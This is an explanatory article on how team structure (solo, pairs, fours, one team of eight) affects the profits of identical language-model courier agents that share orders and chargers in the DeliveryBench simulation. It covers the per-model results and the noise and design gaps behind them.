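# How team structure affects identical language-model agents that share scarce resources

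## What does it mean for copies of one agent to share orders and chargers?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, repeatedly reads its situation, chooses an action and sees the result. A developer can run eight copies as easily as one, and the copies may then need the same server time, calendar slot or parcel to deliver. Someone has to decide whether the copies compete, work in pairs, form larger groups or make up a single team. This choice is their team structure, and it may affect how much they get done even though every copy runs the same model.

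Two food couriers, A and B, are copies of one agent. They stand at the same street corner in a simulated city, each with an electric scooter that is low on battery. The order pool, which is the list of open delivery orders, has one order that pays $12 and two that pay $6, and there is a single charger across the street. Both couriers go for the $12 order and the charger. Mao, Ren and colleagues (2025) built a city of this kind in *DeliveryBench* and put eight copies of a model to work in it, but the street corner and dollar amounts here are invented.

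### One program, several copies

A program turns a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop using the agent's history, *h*ₜ, which holds its task and everything it has done and seen so far. The model maps the history to an action, *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ), and the environment returns an observation, *o*ₜ = E(*a*ₜ). The program then adds the pair (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) to the end of the history and repeats the loop. If the history grows too long for the model to read, the program shortens it.

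On each turn, a courier's model receives maps and a block of text. The text gives the courier's position, energy, battery level, accepted orders and last few actions, the plan the model wrote one step earlier, and an error message if the previous action failed. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning, picks one action from a menu of thirty, and writes a new plan. If A's model picks "move to the charger", the simulator moves A there. If B's scooter is already plugged in, A's attempt to charge fails. The next block of text includes the error, and the model can change its plan to wait or look for another charger. The model's only information about earlier turns is this recent history and whatever it put in its plan.

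Identical agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, which differ only in what each has seen and where it is. In the notation above, A and B have the same π and different *h*. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) states that such agents respond with the same probabilities when given the same input. They can still make different choices, just as two identical dice can land on different faces.

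Human couriers make different choices without planning to, because one knows the back streets and another hates hills. Copies of a model have no such individual differences, so they act differently only because they read different text or by chance. In DeliveryBench, the couriers start with the same stamina, cash and battery charge. Each courier's text includes its own number ("You are Agent 1"), and their histories diverge as they ride. But at the street corner, A and B are reading almost the same text, so they are likely to choose the same order and the same charger.

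### What they share, and what runs short

Couriers can share the city map without harm because A's use of it leaves just as much for B. Economists call such a resource non-rival, and they call a resource rival when one party's use denies it to others. The $12 order is rival because once A accepts it, it leaves the pool and B cannot have it. The charger is rival only while it is in use. It takes one scooter at a time and adds ten units of charge a minute, so charging a battery from 20 to 100 blocks it for eight minutes, unless A unplugs early. The order pool combines both kinds, since everyone can read the list without keeping others from reading it, but each order on it can go to only one courier.

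Rival resources can still be plentiful. Three open orders are enough for two couriers, and in DeliveryBench the simulator refills the pool as couriers take orders. The map on which the eight couriers worked has 24 charging stations, three for every scooter. Mao and colleagues describe "high-value orders and nearby charging spots" as scarce. Scarcity in quality or nearness works differently from scarcity in number, because a courier that loses the better option still has a worse one. If B loses the race for the $12 order, B still has a $6 order to carry, so B loses $6 and the time spent on the attempt.

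*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives researchers' agents a shared overnight computing allowance that is smaller than total demand. Some jobs will go undone however well the agents behave, so good coordination can only help them choose the right ones to drop. Coordination can achieve more with chargers, because which charger is near depends on where a courier is. If B moves to the other side of town, the corner charger is no longer near B, and the two couriers stop competing for it even though nobody has built a second one. Competition for high fares is harder to reduce, because a $12 fare is worth the same amount to every courier, even though the distance to the restaurant varies.

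### Four things a "team" can be

Suppose somebody now declares A and B a team. At least four different things might have changed:

- **Shared pay.** What either courier earns goes into one purse.
- **A shared channel.** They can send each other messages.
- **Permission to help.** The rules let B take over A's order or recharge A's scooter.
- **Common control.** A single decision-maker chooses the moves of both.

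Most human teams have several of these features at once, so the single word "team" is usually clear enough, but it causes trouble in the research literature. Radner (2018), in an encyclopedia entry on the economic theory of teams, defines a team by common interests. The members want the same outcome, but each controls its own decisions and may know different things, so they have shared pay without common control. A mathematical paper in the same tradition, *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023), studies members who minimise one shared cost but cannot pass information to one another, so they have no channel either.

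Paliskara and colleagues use "team" in almost the opposite sense. In their teams, each agent serves a different user with a different goal, and the agents share a resource but have no built-in common goal. A team whose agents can exchange messages is a "peer-to-peer team", and one whose agents cannot is a "silent team". The alternative is a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request and acts for everyone. This is common control, but the users' goals remain separate.

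A channel between agents does not determine whether they cooperate or compete. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) defines cooperation and competition by whether the agents' objectives align or conflict, and it lists channels as a separate part of the system. Two agents in a debate, for example, compete over a working channel. Kim and colleagues make a related distinction between communication, which is passing messages, and coordination, which is strategically directing what the agents do.

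This example shows how much the four can differ. Later in the shift, A has accepted a $12 order but doesn't have enough battery to deliver it. If A charges first, it will deliver late and collect only $4. B has a full battery and time for one delivery. It can take a $6 order from the pool or deliver A's order on time for the full $12. Whoever delivers an order gets the money, and if A gives up its order, it can't finish another before the shift ends. If A keeps its order and B takes the one from the pool, they make $4 + $6 = $10. If B delivers A's order instead, they make $0 + $12 = $12.

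With shared pay alone, A and B split $10 and get $5 each. A handover would give them $6 each, but B doesn't know that A is stuck, and the rules don't allow one. With a channel alone, B learns about the battery but can't do anything about it. With permission alone, B could take A's order but doesn't know that A needs help, so B takes the $6 order instead. The total stays at $10 in all three cases.

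Common control alone does better. A program that moved both couriers would have compared their batteries before either took an order, and given the $12 order to B from the start. The couriers would earn $12 in total, all of it B's, without transferring orders, sending messages or pooling their earnings.

When the couriers have a channel and permission to help but are paid separately, they can make the handover, yet A has a reason not to ask for it because asking costs A $4. Pooling their pay removes that reason, since the handover then raises A's share from $5 to $6. This reasoning assumes that a courier maximises its own income. A language model trained to be helpful might agree to much more than such a courier would.

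Teammates in DeliveryBench can talk, hand off orders and recharge one another's scooters. Each courier still makes its own decisions, and Mao and colleagues describe no pooling of income. They say agents must balance their own utility against support for teammates. Because teammates who can talk can always help one another too, a difference in profit between two team structures cannot show whether being able to talk or being allowed to help was responsible.

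### Eight couriers in four structures

A team structure is written as teams × members, so 4×2 means four teams of two. Eight couriers can be divided into equal teams in four ways.

| Structure | Division | Teammates of each courier | Couriers outside its team | Pairs that can talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×1 | eight couriers on their own | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 4×2 | four pairs | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2×4 | two groups of four | 3 | 4 | 12 |
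| 1×8 | one team of eight | 7 | 0 | 28 |

The last column is based on the number of pairs in a team of *m* members, which is *m*(*m* − 1)/2. This number grows much faster than the number of teammates. In 1×8, each courier has seven teammates who may ask it for something, and the team has 28 possible conversations, seven times as many as the four teams of two have in total.

In every row of the table, all eight couriers draw on one order pool and one set of charging stations, however they are divided into teams. Mao and colleagues call 8×1 "purely competitive" and 1×8 "fully cooperative", but even in 1×8, an order that one courier accepts is no longer available to the other seven. The team of eight also lacks common control just as much as 8×1 does, because each courier is a separate loop with its own text to read and its own action to choose.

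### Profit per courier and profit of the fleet

A courier's profit is its income minus its expenses, per simulated hour. Per-agent profit is the average across couriers. Fleet profit is the sum, which equals per-agent profit times the number of couriers. As long as that number stays at eight, both measures rank the four structures in the same order.

Per-agent profit and fleet profit can move in opposite directions when the number of couriers changes. Suppose a courier alone in the city, with no competition for orders or chargers, makes $20 an hour. When a second courier arrives, the two compete and each makes $14. Per-agent profit has fallen by 30 per cent, but fleet profit has risen by 40 per cent, to $28. With a third courier, each makes $9 and the fleet makes $27, so both figures fall.

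More generally, *n* couriers together make more than a lone courier whenever each makes more than 1/*n* of what the lone courier made. With eight couriers, each must make more than an eighth, or $2.50 an hour in this example. Per-agent profit can therefore fall steeply between one courier and eight while the fleet earns several times as much in total, so the fall alone doesn't show that the extra couriers were useless.

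Someone who sends out one agent to earn money will care about per-agent profit, or more precisely about that one agent's profit. A company that owns all eight will care about the fleet's total profit. It will also have to subtract the cost of running eight copies of a model, because DeliveryBench counts only purchases inside the city, such as charging and car rental, as expenses.

Neither figure shows how the money is divided. When B carried A's order, the average for the two couriers rose from $5 to $6, but A's earnings fell from $4 to nothing.

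## How was the eight-courier experiment set up?

The couriers in DeliveryBench are vision-language models, which are language models that also read images. Each tries to make as much profit as possible in a shift of up to two simulated hours. Mao and colleagues first tested couriers one at a time in nine cities of different sizes, then ran the eight-courier experiment in one of those cities.

### The city and a courier's round

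The eight couriers work on a medium-sized map with 20 roads in a simulator called SimWorld. The map has 24 charging stations, five restaurants, seven stores, three rest areas, three car rental stations and one hospital. A single bus circles between six stops.

A round starts when a courier opens the order pool. Each order has a restaurant, a home address, a wage and a time limit. The simulator picks the restaurant and the home at random, then calculates the wage and the time limit from the distance between them, with a little random variation. Once the courier accepts an order, the restaurant starts cooking. The courier travels there, waits if the food isn't ready, packs it into an insulated bag and takes it to the customer. A courier can hold several orders at once. In the sample courier text that Mao and colleagues print, the courier has three orders open and is carrying one.

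A courier can choose "move to" and a destination, and the simulator takes it there by the shortest route. When Mao and colleagues removed this command and left the models with only single steps and turns, no courier completed an order. With the command available, the experiment mainly tests how well the models plan which orders to take, in what sequence, and when to stop and charge.

The courier must also decide whether to leave the food at the door, knock, call the customer or hand it over in person. Four in ten orders include special requests, and a note such as "I'm in a meeting" means the courier should leave the food and go. There are 22 kinds of food. Ice cream melts beside a hot dish, rough riding damages cakes and soups, and strong-smelling food taints other food in the same compartment. A meal starts to change as soon as the kitchen finishes it, even if no courier is there to collect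 it.

Couriers can travel in several ways, which differ in speed and in how much stamina they use:

| Way of travelling | Speed (metres per second) | Stamina used per 100 m | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 2 | 8% | none |
| Riding the scooter | 6 | 1% | 4 units of battery per 100 m |
| Pushing the scooter | 1.5 | 10% | none |
| Rented car | 12 | 0.8% | rental by the minute |
| Bus | 10 | 0.6% | $1 fare |

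When a scooter's battery is flat, the courier can leave it behind and walk at a third of riding speed, or push it at a quarter. Both are much more tiring than riding. Walking 1,250 metres uses up a full store of stamina, and a courier that runs out collapses and goes to hospital. The hospital charges $5 and keeps the courier for 30 minutes, a quarter of the shift. Resting restores 10 per cent of stamina a minute for free, while an energy drink restores 50 per cent for $6.

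Some of the published prices and ranges are inconsistent. Mao and colleagues give the car rental as $1 a minute in one place and $0.50 in another. The battery use in the table implies that a fully charged scooter can travel 2,500 metres, but the sample text gives its range as 5,000 metres. The calculations below use 2,500 metres and mention the longer range where it matters.

### How an order becomes profit

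The formula for a courier's net profit, *P*, splits its income into two parts:

*P* = *E*<sub>base</sub> + *E*<sub>rating</sub> − *C*

*E*<sub>base</sub> is the wages for completed deliveries. The courier gets the full wage if it delivers within the time limit or a short grace period. After that the wage shrinks with the delay, but never below 30 per cent of the full wage. *E*<sub>rating</sub> is the bonus or penalty from the customer's rating, which is zero to five stars for the waiting time, the condition of the food and how the courier handed it over. A rating above three stars earns a bonus of up to $3, and one below three costs the courier $2. *C* is what the courier spends during the shift on things such as charging, drinks, bus fares and car rental.

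One order in the sample text pays $9.42, and the customer lives 627 metres from the restaurant in a straight line. Riding that far uses at least 25 units of battery, which cost $1.25 to replace. If the courier arrives on time and gets the full bonus, it makes

$9.42 + $3.00 − $1.25 = $11.17.

If it arrives so late that the wage falls to the minimum, and the customer gives fewer than three stars, it makes

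$2.83 − $2.00 − $1.25 = −$0.42.

The courier would then have been better off leaving the order in the pool. This matters for teams because a handover takes time. If B promises to take over A's order and then doesn't come, the food keeps cooling and the wage may start to shrink, so the order can lose most of its value while still counting as accepted.

### The start of the shift and the clock

Every courier starts with full stamina, $100 in cash, an insulated bag and a scooter charged to 50 per cent. The weather is always sunny and 22°C. At full riding speed, half a battery lasts about three and a half minutes, or seven minutes with the longer range. All eight therefore need power early in the shift, at roughly the same time. Mao and colleagues write that couriers begin at "a designated starting location", which suggests that all eight set off from the same place.

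A shift ends after two simulated hours or 300 calls to the model, whichever comes first. Each call produces one action, so a courier reaches the full two hours only if its actions take at least 24 seconds on average. A ride across town can take several minutes, but looking at the order pool or sending a message probably takes much less. A courier that often does either could use up its calls before the two hours are over.

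While a courier's model is thinking, the simulator pauses the courier's clock, the order timers and the changes in the food. Mao and colleagues did this so that a slow connection wouldn't put a model at a disadvantage. As a result, a courier in DeliveryBench loses no simulated time while its model processes a teammate's request, whereas human couriers lose time when they stop to discuss a handover. Coordination overhead is the time, messages and attention that agents spend on one another instead of on the task. In DeliveryBench, it still uses up calls, travelling time and space in the text that the model reads.

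### Seven models

Mao and colleagues tested seven models, using copies of a single model in each eight-courier run. Four are closed models, available only through their developers' services: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anyone can download and run the other three: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes, with 72 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

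Developers can choose how much GPT-5 reasons before it answers, and Mao and colleagues used the lowest setting, "minimal". They also limited every model's reply, including its reasoning, action and new plan, to 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words. GPT-5's results therefore show how well it works with very little reasoning. The experiment didn't test whether more reasoning would help it plan its charging better or change how it handles its teammates' requests.

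Mao and colleagues also set the model's temperature to 0. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and the temperature controls how much chance affects which word it picks. At 0, the model picks the most probable word every time. This removes most of the randomness that could lead two copies to make different choices after reading the same text. Repeated runs with single couriers still differed by two or three dollars an hour, but differences in the copies' behavior had to come mainly from differences in what they read.

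Three people also worked shifts under the same rules, using a screen that showed the map and their orders. Each worked alone, so the experiment has no human team to compare with the teams of models.

### What changes from one team structure to the next

The team structures range from eight separate couriers (8×1) to one team of eight (1×8) and differ only in which couriers can message each other and respond to each other's requests for help.

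A help request is a message asking a teammate to take over an order or restore a resource, for example by recharging a scooter. Suppose courier A has a flat battery and an order waiting at a restaurant. A posts a request, and courier B views the open requests and accepts it. B then has to either collect and deliver the food or deal with A's scooter. Posting, viewing and accepting are separate choices on the couriers' menu of actions, so the two couriers may use three calls before either of them moves.

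Accepting a request is also separate from carrying it out. Mao and colleagues describe no penalty for a courier that accepts and then does something else, so follow-through (giving the promised help) depends on the model. B has to keep the promise in its plan from one step to the next, alongside its own orders.

Larger teams could do better because help is usually closer. In a pair, A's only teammate may be across town when A needs help, while in a team of eight, A can ask any of seven couriers. But each courier can also receive requests from seven others, and one that stops to help too often won't finish its own deliveries. Comparing the four structures shows which effect is larger for a given model.

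Mao and colleagues also ran each model as a lone courier on the same map, a setup they write as 1×1. Going from 1×1 to 8×1 adds seven competitors and no teammates, so it measures the effect of crowding. Going from 8×1 to any of the other three setups keeps the number of couriers the same but gives them teammates.

### How scarce are the chargers?

There is always a free charger somewhere in the city. The capacity-to-population ratio is the number of agents a resource can serve at once divided by the number that want it. This ratio is 24/8 = 3 for the chargers as a whole, but 1/8 for a single charger that all eight couriers want.

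Charging a scooter from 50 to 100 per cent uses 50 units of power, which takes five minutes at 10 units a minute and costs $2.50 at $0.05 a unit. If all eight couriers took their half-charged scooters to the same charger at the start of the shift, the last one would wait 35 minutes while 23 other chargers stood empty.

Demand for chargers is also modest over the whole shift. A scooter at full speed covers 360 metres a minute and uses 14.4 units of battery, so each minute of riding needs 1.44 minutes of charging. A scooter that only rode and charged would spend about 59 per cent of its time plugged in. Eight such scooters would occupy between four and five of the 24 chargers on average, or between three and four with the longer range. The couriers also wait for food, rest and walk, so they would use fewer chargers, provided they unplug their scooters when they have enough charge.

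Queues can therefore form only when couriers choose the same charger, and a courier can avoid waiting by using a battery pack, which stores sell for $10 and which fully recharges a scooter. The best model earned about $30 an hour when it worked alone, or $0.50 a minute. At that rate, a five-minute charge with no queue costs $5, half for power and half for time. A ten-minute wait in a queue raises the total to $10, the price of a pack. A queue therefore adds at most about $5 to the cost of a charge for a courier that already has a pack, and less for a courier that earns less per hour.

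A courier can also walk to a nearby restaurant while its scooter charges. In the sample text, the scooter is parked with a full battery while its owner collects food on foot. But this depends on good planning, and Mao and colleagues found that models often waited for the battery when they could have been picking up an order. A courier that plans poorly therefore loses working time when there is a queue.

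### How scarce are good orders?

The order pool always holds ten open orders, so eight couriers can't use up the supply. If each courier wants one order at a time, the capacity-to-population ratio is 1.25, but a courier that takes three at once leaves fewer for the others until new ones appear.

Couriers that share the pool have less choice of orders than a courier working alone. Suppose a lone courier accepts five orders during its shift. It has then seen 15 orders, the original ten and five replacements, and taken a third of them. If eight couriers accept five each, they have together seen 50 orders and taken 40, or four-fifths. In general, *n* couriers who accept *k* orders each take *nk* out of 10 + *nk*. The eight couriers therefore have to accept many orders that a lone courier would have ignored.

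Teammates can divide the orders among themselves better, although forming teams adds no orders to the pool. An order's wage depends mostly on its distance, so higher-paying orders usually require longer rides. To rate a courier's choices, Mao and colleagues consider whether it can meet the deadline, how the pay compares with the cost, and whether the route fits where the courier is already going. An order that is a detour for one courier may be on another's way. With only five restaurants on the map, each has two open orders on average, so a courier already collecting one meal may be able to take a second from the same restaurant with little extra riding. If teammates told one another where they were heading, each could leave the orders that suit someone else. Couriers who worked in different parts of town would get some of the same benefit without messages.

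### What the published design leaves open

Mao and colleagues don't say whether couriers in a team are told to maximise their own profit or their team's. The instructions they print break off at the words "Your primary goal is...". It is also unclear whether teammates share their pay, or who gets the wage when one courier finishes another's order.

The couriers are probably paid separately, though the evidence doesn't settle it. The profit formula applies to a single courier, and the sample text shows one courier's earnings, $97.38, with no team total. Mao and colleagues also describe a balance between an agent's own utility and support for its teammates, which would be odd if the couriers pooled their earnings.

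The public descriptions of the code and the project don't answer the question either. Mao and colleagues' guide to the code lists settings for enabling several couriers and choosing how many, but none for dividing them into teams or pooling their pay. The guide refers readers to a longer configuration document for other settings and to a template file for the prompts. The project page describes couriers that collaborate and compete, but doesn't mention team pay.

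How to interpret the results depends on whether the instructions tell each courier to maximise its own profit or the team's. A courier told to maximise its own profit may be following instructions when it ignores a teammate's request, so low earnings in the team of eight would be weak evidence of how well the model can cooperate when cooperation is its goal. The same earnings would be a failure to cooperate if the instructions named the team's profit as the goal.

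Pausing the clock while a model thinks is simple with one courier, since the whole city can wait. With eight, the simulator could stop everyone whenever one model is thinking, or stop only that courier's clock and let the others keep working. In the second case, B might take the $12 order while A is still deciding whether to accept it. Mao and colleagues say they pause "each agent's lifetime clock", but they don't explain what the other seven couriers do in the meantime. Copies of one model probably take about the same time to think, so no courier should have a lasting advantage, but chance delays could decide who gets a particular order.

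The number of eight-courier runs is also unknown. Mao and colleagues state in a general description of their experiments that they evaluated each model over eight independent runs per map, but they don't repeat the figure for the teams. One run with eight couriers can take up to 2,400 calls, so running each of seven models once in each of four structures would take up to 67,200. Eight runs of each would take up to 537,600, about three and a half times as many as all the single-courier runs in the nine cities. The researchers may have done all eight, or they may have done fewer to save money.

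With only one run per structure, each result would depend on a single shift. Averaging over eight couriers would help less than if they were independent, because they draw on the same orders and affect one another's choices. If several happened to crowd around one charger early on, the delay would lower the average for the whole city, and a second run might have come out differently.

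## Which team structure earned the most?

Couriers in pairs earned the most, averaging about $12.2 an hour across the seven models. Couriers working separately made $10.0, those in the single team of eight made $8.1, and those in groups of four made $7.2. A courier alone in the city made $17.4.

The models differ widely, though. The table gives Mao and colleagues' published figures for each model, in dollars of profit per courier per simulated hour. Bold marks the best of the four team structures for each model, and the bottom row gives the unweighted mean across models.

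| Model | 8×1 | 4×2 | 2×4 | 1×8 | Lone courier (1×1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.2 | **22.6** | 10.4 | 9.6 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.2 | **24.3** | 12.6 | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5 | **20.5** | 19.5 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.0 | **6.9** | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 4.5 | 7.0 | **8.7** | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 3.0 | **4.6** | 3.4 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
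| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 1.4 | **2.0** | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Mean | 10.0 | 12.2 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 17.4 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 account for 63 to 80 per cent of the total used to calculate each mean, so the means in the bottom row mostly reflect those three models. With the three models that anyone can download, groups of four and pairs both earned about $4.5 per courier.

All the models did this job poorly compared with people. On the three medium-sized maps, people working alone averaged $51.5 an hour, while the best lone model, Claude, averaged $31.2. Much of the difference came from people carrying several meals at once. Mao and colleagues measure this by adding up the time a courier spends on each delivery, counting overlapping deliveries separately, and dividing the total by the length of the shift. People scored 2.9, so they had nearly three deliveries under way on average. No model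 scored above 0.98. Eight people would probably compete for orders much harder than eight of these models did.

### The cost of company

With seven competitors in the city (8×1), GPT-5 and Gemini each lost about 25 per cent of the profit they made alone, Qwen-32B lost half, Claude and Qwen-72B lost 55 per cent, and GPT-4o lost 69 per cent. Llama lost nothing, but it had made only $1.4 an hour alone. Mao and colleagues single out GPT-4o for the steepest drop, which is correct in percentage terms, but Claude lost more in dollars, at $17.5 an hour compared with GPT-4o's $11.6.

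How well a model's couriers perform alone doesn't predict how much profit they lose when they share resources with others. Claude couriers working alone ran out of battery or stamina about once an hour, less often than any other model's, yet Claude lost more than half its profit in 8×1. Gemini's couriers ran out 1.4 times an hour and delivered only 27 per cent of their orders on time, compared with 38 per cent for GPT-4o, but they kept three-quarters of their profit.

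Charging habits might explain part of the difference between Claude and GPT-5. Mao and colleagues observed that Claude tends to stop its other work and go to a charging station when its battery is low, whereas GPT-5 often finishes its deliveries on a nearly empty battery. Eight agents with Claude's habit would use chargers more often than eight with GPT-5's, and would lose more time if they chose the same charger. But Mao and colleagues don't publish waiting times, so readers can't test this explanation or separate the earnings lost to queues from those lost to having fewer good orders to choose from.

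### What a partner adds

Claude's couriers gained the most from working in pairs instead of separately, with earnings up 59 per cent, from $14.2 to $22.6 an hour. Earnings rose by more than half for both Qwen models, though from a low base, and by 15 per cent for Gemini. GPT-4o's couriers made 20 cents an hour more, while GPT-5's couriers made a dollar less, falling from $20.5 to $19.5.

The mean gain was $2.2 per courier, and Claude accounted for more than half of it. The other six models gained $1.2 on average.

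A single teammate restored roughly half of the earnings that four quite different models had lost to crowding. Claude lost $17.5 an hour when seven competitors arrived and recovered $8.4, or 48 per cent, when one of the seven became a teammate. Gemini recovered 43 per cent, Qwen-72B 45 and Qwen-32B 53. Of the two other models that had lost money, GPT-4o recovered 2 per cent and GPT-5 nothing.

Mao and colleagues say that profit in small teams remains well below a lone courier's. This is true of every model except Llama, whose paired couriers made 60 cents an hour more than a lone one.

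### Are pairs the best structure?

Mao and colleagues write that "most models perform best in pairs". This holds for Claude, Gemini, Qwen-32B and Llama, four of the seven models. GPT-5 did best with no teams at all, GPT-4o in one team of eight, and Qwen-72B in groups of four.

Pairs ranked first for four of the seven models and second for the other three, which is stronger evidence for pairs than the four first places alone. If team structure made no difference, pairs would finish in the top two for all seven models only once in 128 tries. Any of the four structures could have finished in the top two every time, so a fairer figure is 4 in 128, or about 3 per cent. Friedman's test, a standard way to compare the ranks of all four structures at once, gives a weaker result, because chance alone would produce ranks at least this uneven about 7 per cent of the time.

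The seven models were not independent trials, although both calculations treat them that way. All the couriers worked on one map, and Mao and colleagues fixed the simulator's random seeds so that every run would generate the same orders. This makes the comparison between structures fairer, because no structure gets luckier orders. But if those orders happened to suit pairs, they could have favored pairs with every model.

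No model's profit fell at every step from eight teams of one (8×1) to one team of eight (1×8), so the table gives less support to the idea that profit falls as teams grow. Four of the seven models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama) earned the least in teams of four. GPT-5 earned nearly twice as much in one team of eight ($16.5) as in teams of four ($8.7). Only Claude and Qwen-32B earned the least in the team of eight.

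Earnings changed most between pairs and groups of four. Six of the seven models earned less in fours. Among the three strongest, earnings fell by 55 per cent for GPT-5, 54 per cent for Claude and 48 per cent for Gemini. Mao and colleagues attribute the decline in larger teams to coordination overhead, including couriers forgetting to give help they had promised. That could explain why fours earned less than pairs, but if the overhead grew with every extra teammate, the team of eight should have earned even less.

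### What the whole fleet earns

Going from one courier to eight lowered profit per agent in almost every case but raised the fleet's total profit in every case. Eight Claude couriers working in pairs made $22.6 an hour each, or about $181 together, 5.7 times as much as a lone Claude courier. Gemini couriers in pairs made the most of any fleet, $194 an hour. The worst case was Qwen-32B in one team of eight, which still made $11.2 an hour in total, compared with $6.0 for one courier.

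Going from one Claude courier to eight raised fleet profit by $149 ($21 per added courier) when they worked in pairs, and by $45 ($6.4 per added courier) when they worked as one team. If the simulated dollars were real, a Claude courier that used all 300 of its calls in a two-hour shift would cover its own cost only if each call cost less than about 4 cents in the team of eight, or 14 cents in pairs.

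These are averages over the seven added couriers, and the eighth may have added much less than the second or even lowered the total. Mao and colleagues ran either one courier or eight, so their results don't show how many couriers maximize the fleet's total profit.

Eight Claude couriers, each working alone in a separate city, would together have made $254 an hour. When they shared one city, the fleet made $73 an hour less than that working in pairs and $177 less working as a single team.

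### How much of this is noise?

Mao and colleagues give no margin of error for any figure in the table. For single couriers, they measured the noise by repeating the experiment three times with two of the models, averaging eight runs each time. Gemini made $28.46 ± 2.52 an hour and Qwen-72B made $5.96 ± 2.82. They describe this variation as low, though it is nearly half of Qwen-72B's profit, compared with about 9 per cent of Gemini's.

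The ± figures are presumably standard deviations, which measure how far results typically fall from their average. Mao and colleagues don't make clear whether the figures describe single runs or averages of eight runs. Which gaps in the table are convincing depends on this.

By the usual rule of thumb, a gap between two averages is convincing when it exceeds two standard deviations of that gap. If Gemini's 2.52 is the standard deviation of eight-run averages, the gap has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.52, or about $3.6, and must exceed about $7. If 2.52 is instead the standard deviation of single runs, an eight-run average has a standard deviation of 2.52/√8, or about $0.9, and a gap of $2.5 is enough. The lower threshold also assumes that Mao and colleagues ran each team structure eight times, which they don't state.

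The next table shows how much per-agent profit changed at each step, in dollars an hour.

| Model | 8×1 to 4×2 | 4×2 to 2×4 | 2×4 to 1×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.0 | −10.8 | +7.8 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +8.4 | −12.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.1 | −11.7 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | +2.5 | +1.7 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | +1.6 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | +0.6 | −0.7 | +0.2 |

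If the noise is similar for all seven models, the three large falls from pairs to teams of four exceed even the higher threshold, as do Claude's gain from pairing and, narrowly, GPT-5's recovery in the team of eight. Gemini's gain from pairing exceeds only the lower threshold. GPT-4o's best and worst structures are $1.9 apart and Llama's are 70 cents apart, so the ranking of structures means very little for those two models. Of the four models that did best in pairs, only Claude earned clearly more in pairs than in its second-best structure.

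Runs with several couriers may be noisier than runs with one, because the couriers affect one another. *SimWorld* (2025), which introduced the simulator that DeliveryBench uses, includes an earlier delivery task in which 20 copies of one model bid against one another for orders. Over three simulations, the standard deviation of profit was 30 per cent of the mean for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32 per cent for GPT-4o, but only 7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also appears in DeliveryBench.

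The rules and scoring of that task differ from DeliveryBench's, so only the percentages apply here, and only roughly. If Claude's couriers in DeliveryBench also varied by 30 per cent from run to run, the gap between single runs of 8×1 and 4×2 would have a standard deviation of about $8, and Claude's gain of $8.4 could easily be luck. With eight runs of each, the standard deviation would be $2.8, and the gain would be about three times as large. The strength of the best evidence for pairing therefore depends on the number of runs, which Mao and colleagues haven't published. Gemini's fall from pairs to fours is less likely to be luck, because if its runs varied by 7 per cent, the fall would be nearly six standard deviations even with one run of each.

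Setting the temperature to 0, as Mao and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared ten runs of each combination of model, agent program and temperature, and the results still varied at temperature 0. In one case the variance rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per cent when the temperature fell from 0.6 to 0. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of the agent set-ups in its four tasks finished the task in some runs but not in others.

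One model's noise also doesn't reliably predict another's. The set-ups with higher scores varied less in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, but in *SimWorld* the two models with the highest profits had the largest standard deviations.

### Two baselines for one model

Mao and colleagues report two different profits for a lone Qwen-72B courier on the 20-road map. It makes $10.1 an hour in the team comparison but $2.3 in a separate test of ways to improve the models, even though the planning set-up is the same. GPT-5 and Claude each have the same baseline in both tests.

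All four of Qwen-72B's team results, from $4.5 to $8.7, lie between the two figures for a lone courier. Couriers in every structure therefore earn less than a lone courier if the baseline is $10.1, and more if it is $2.3. The repeated runs gave a baseline of $5.96, by which a courier in 8×1 earns less than a lone one, while couriers in pairs and fours earn more.

A gap of $7.8 would be large even for a model this noisy, and the $2.3 may come, at least partly, from a different set of maps. Mao and colleagues also score each model's behavior on ten measures, such as punctuality and food quality. Nine of the ten scores that accompany the $2.3 result match those in their main single-courier analysis, which covers all nine cities, and the tenth differs by 0.01. The scores for GPT-5 and Claude don't match in this way. Qwen-72B's average profit over the nine cities was about $3.0. If the maps do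 differ, the conflict is more likely a labelling error than evidence of extreme variation, and the $10.1 is still somewhat high compared with the repeated runs.

### Team size and rivals change together

Even without noise, comparing the four structures couldn't isolate the effect of team size. A courier in a team of *m* has *m* − 1 teammates and 8 − *m* outsiders, so going from pairs to fours adds two teammates and removes two outsiders. It also cuts each team's rivals from three to one and triples the number of pairs of couriers that can talk to each other.

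Suppose each teammate changes a courier's profit by *b* dollars and each outsider changes it by *c*. If a lone courier makes *a*, then

*P* = *a* + *b*(*m* − 1) + *c*(8 − *m*) = (*a* + 7*c*) + (*b* − *c*)(*m* − 1).

Comparing the four structures gives only the difference *b* − *c*. A courier might earn more in a larger team because teammates are useful, or because outsiders do more harm than teammates.

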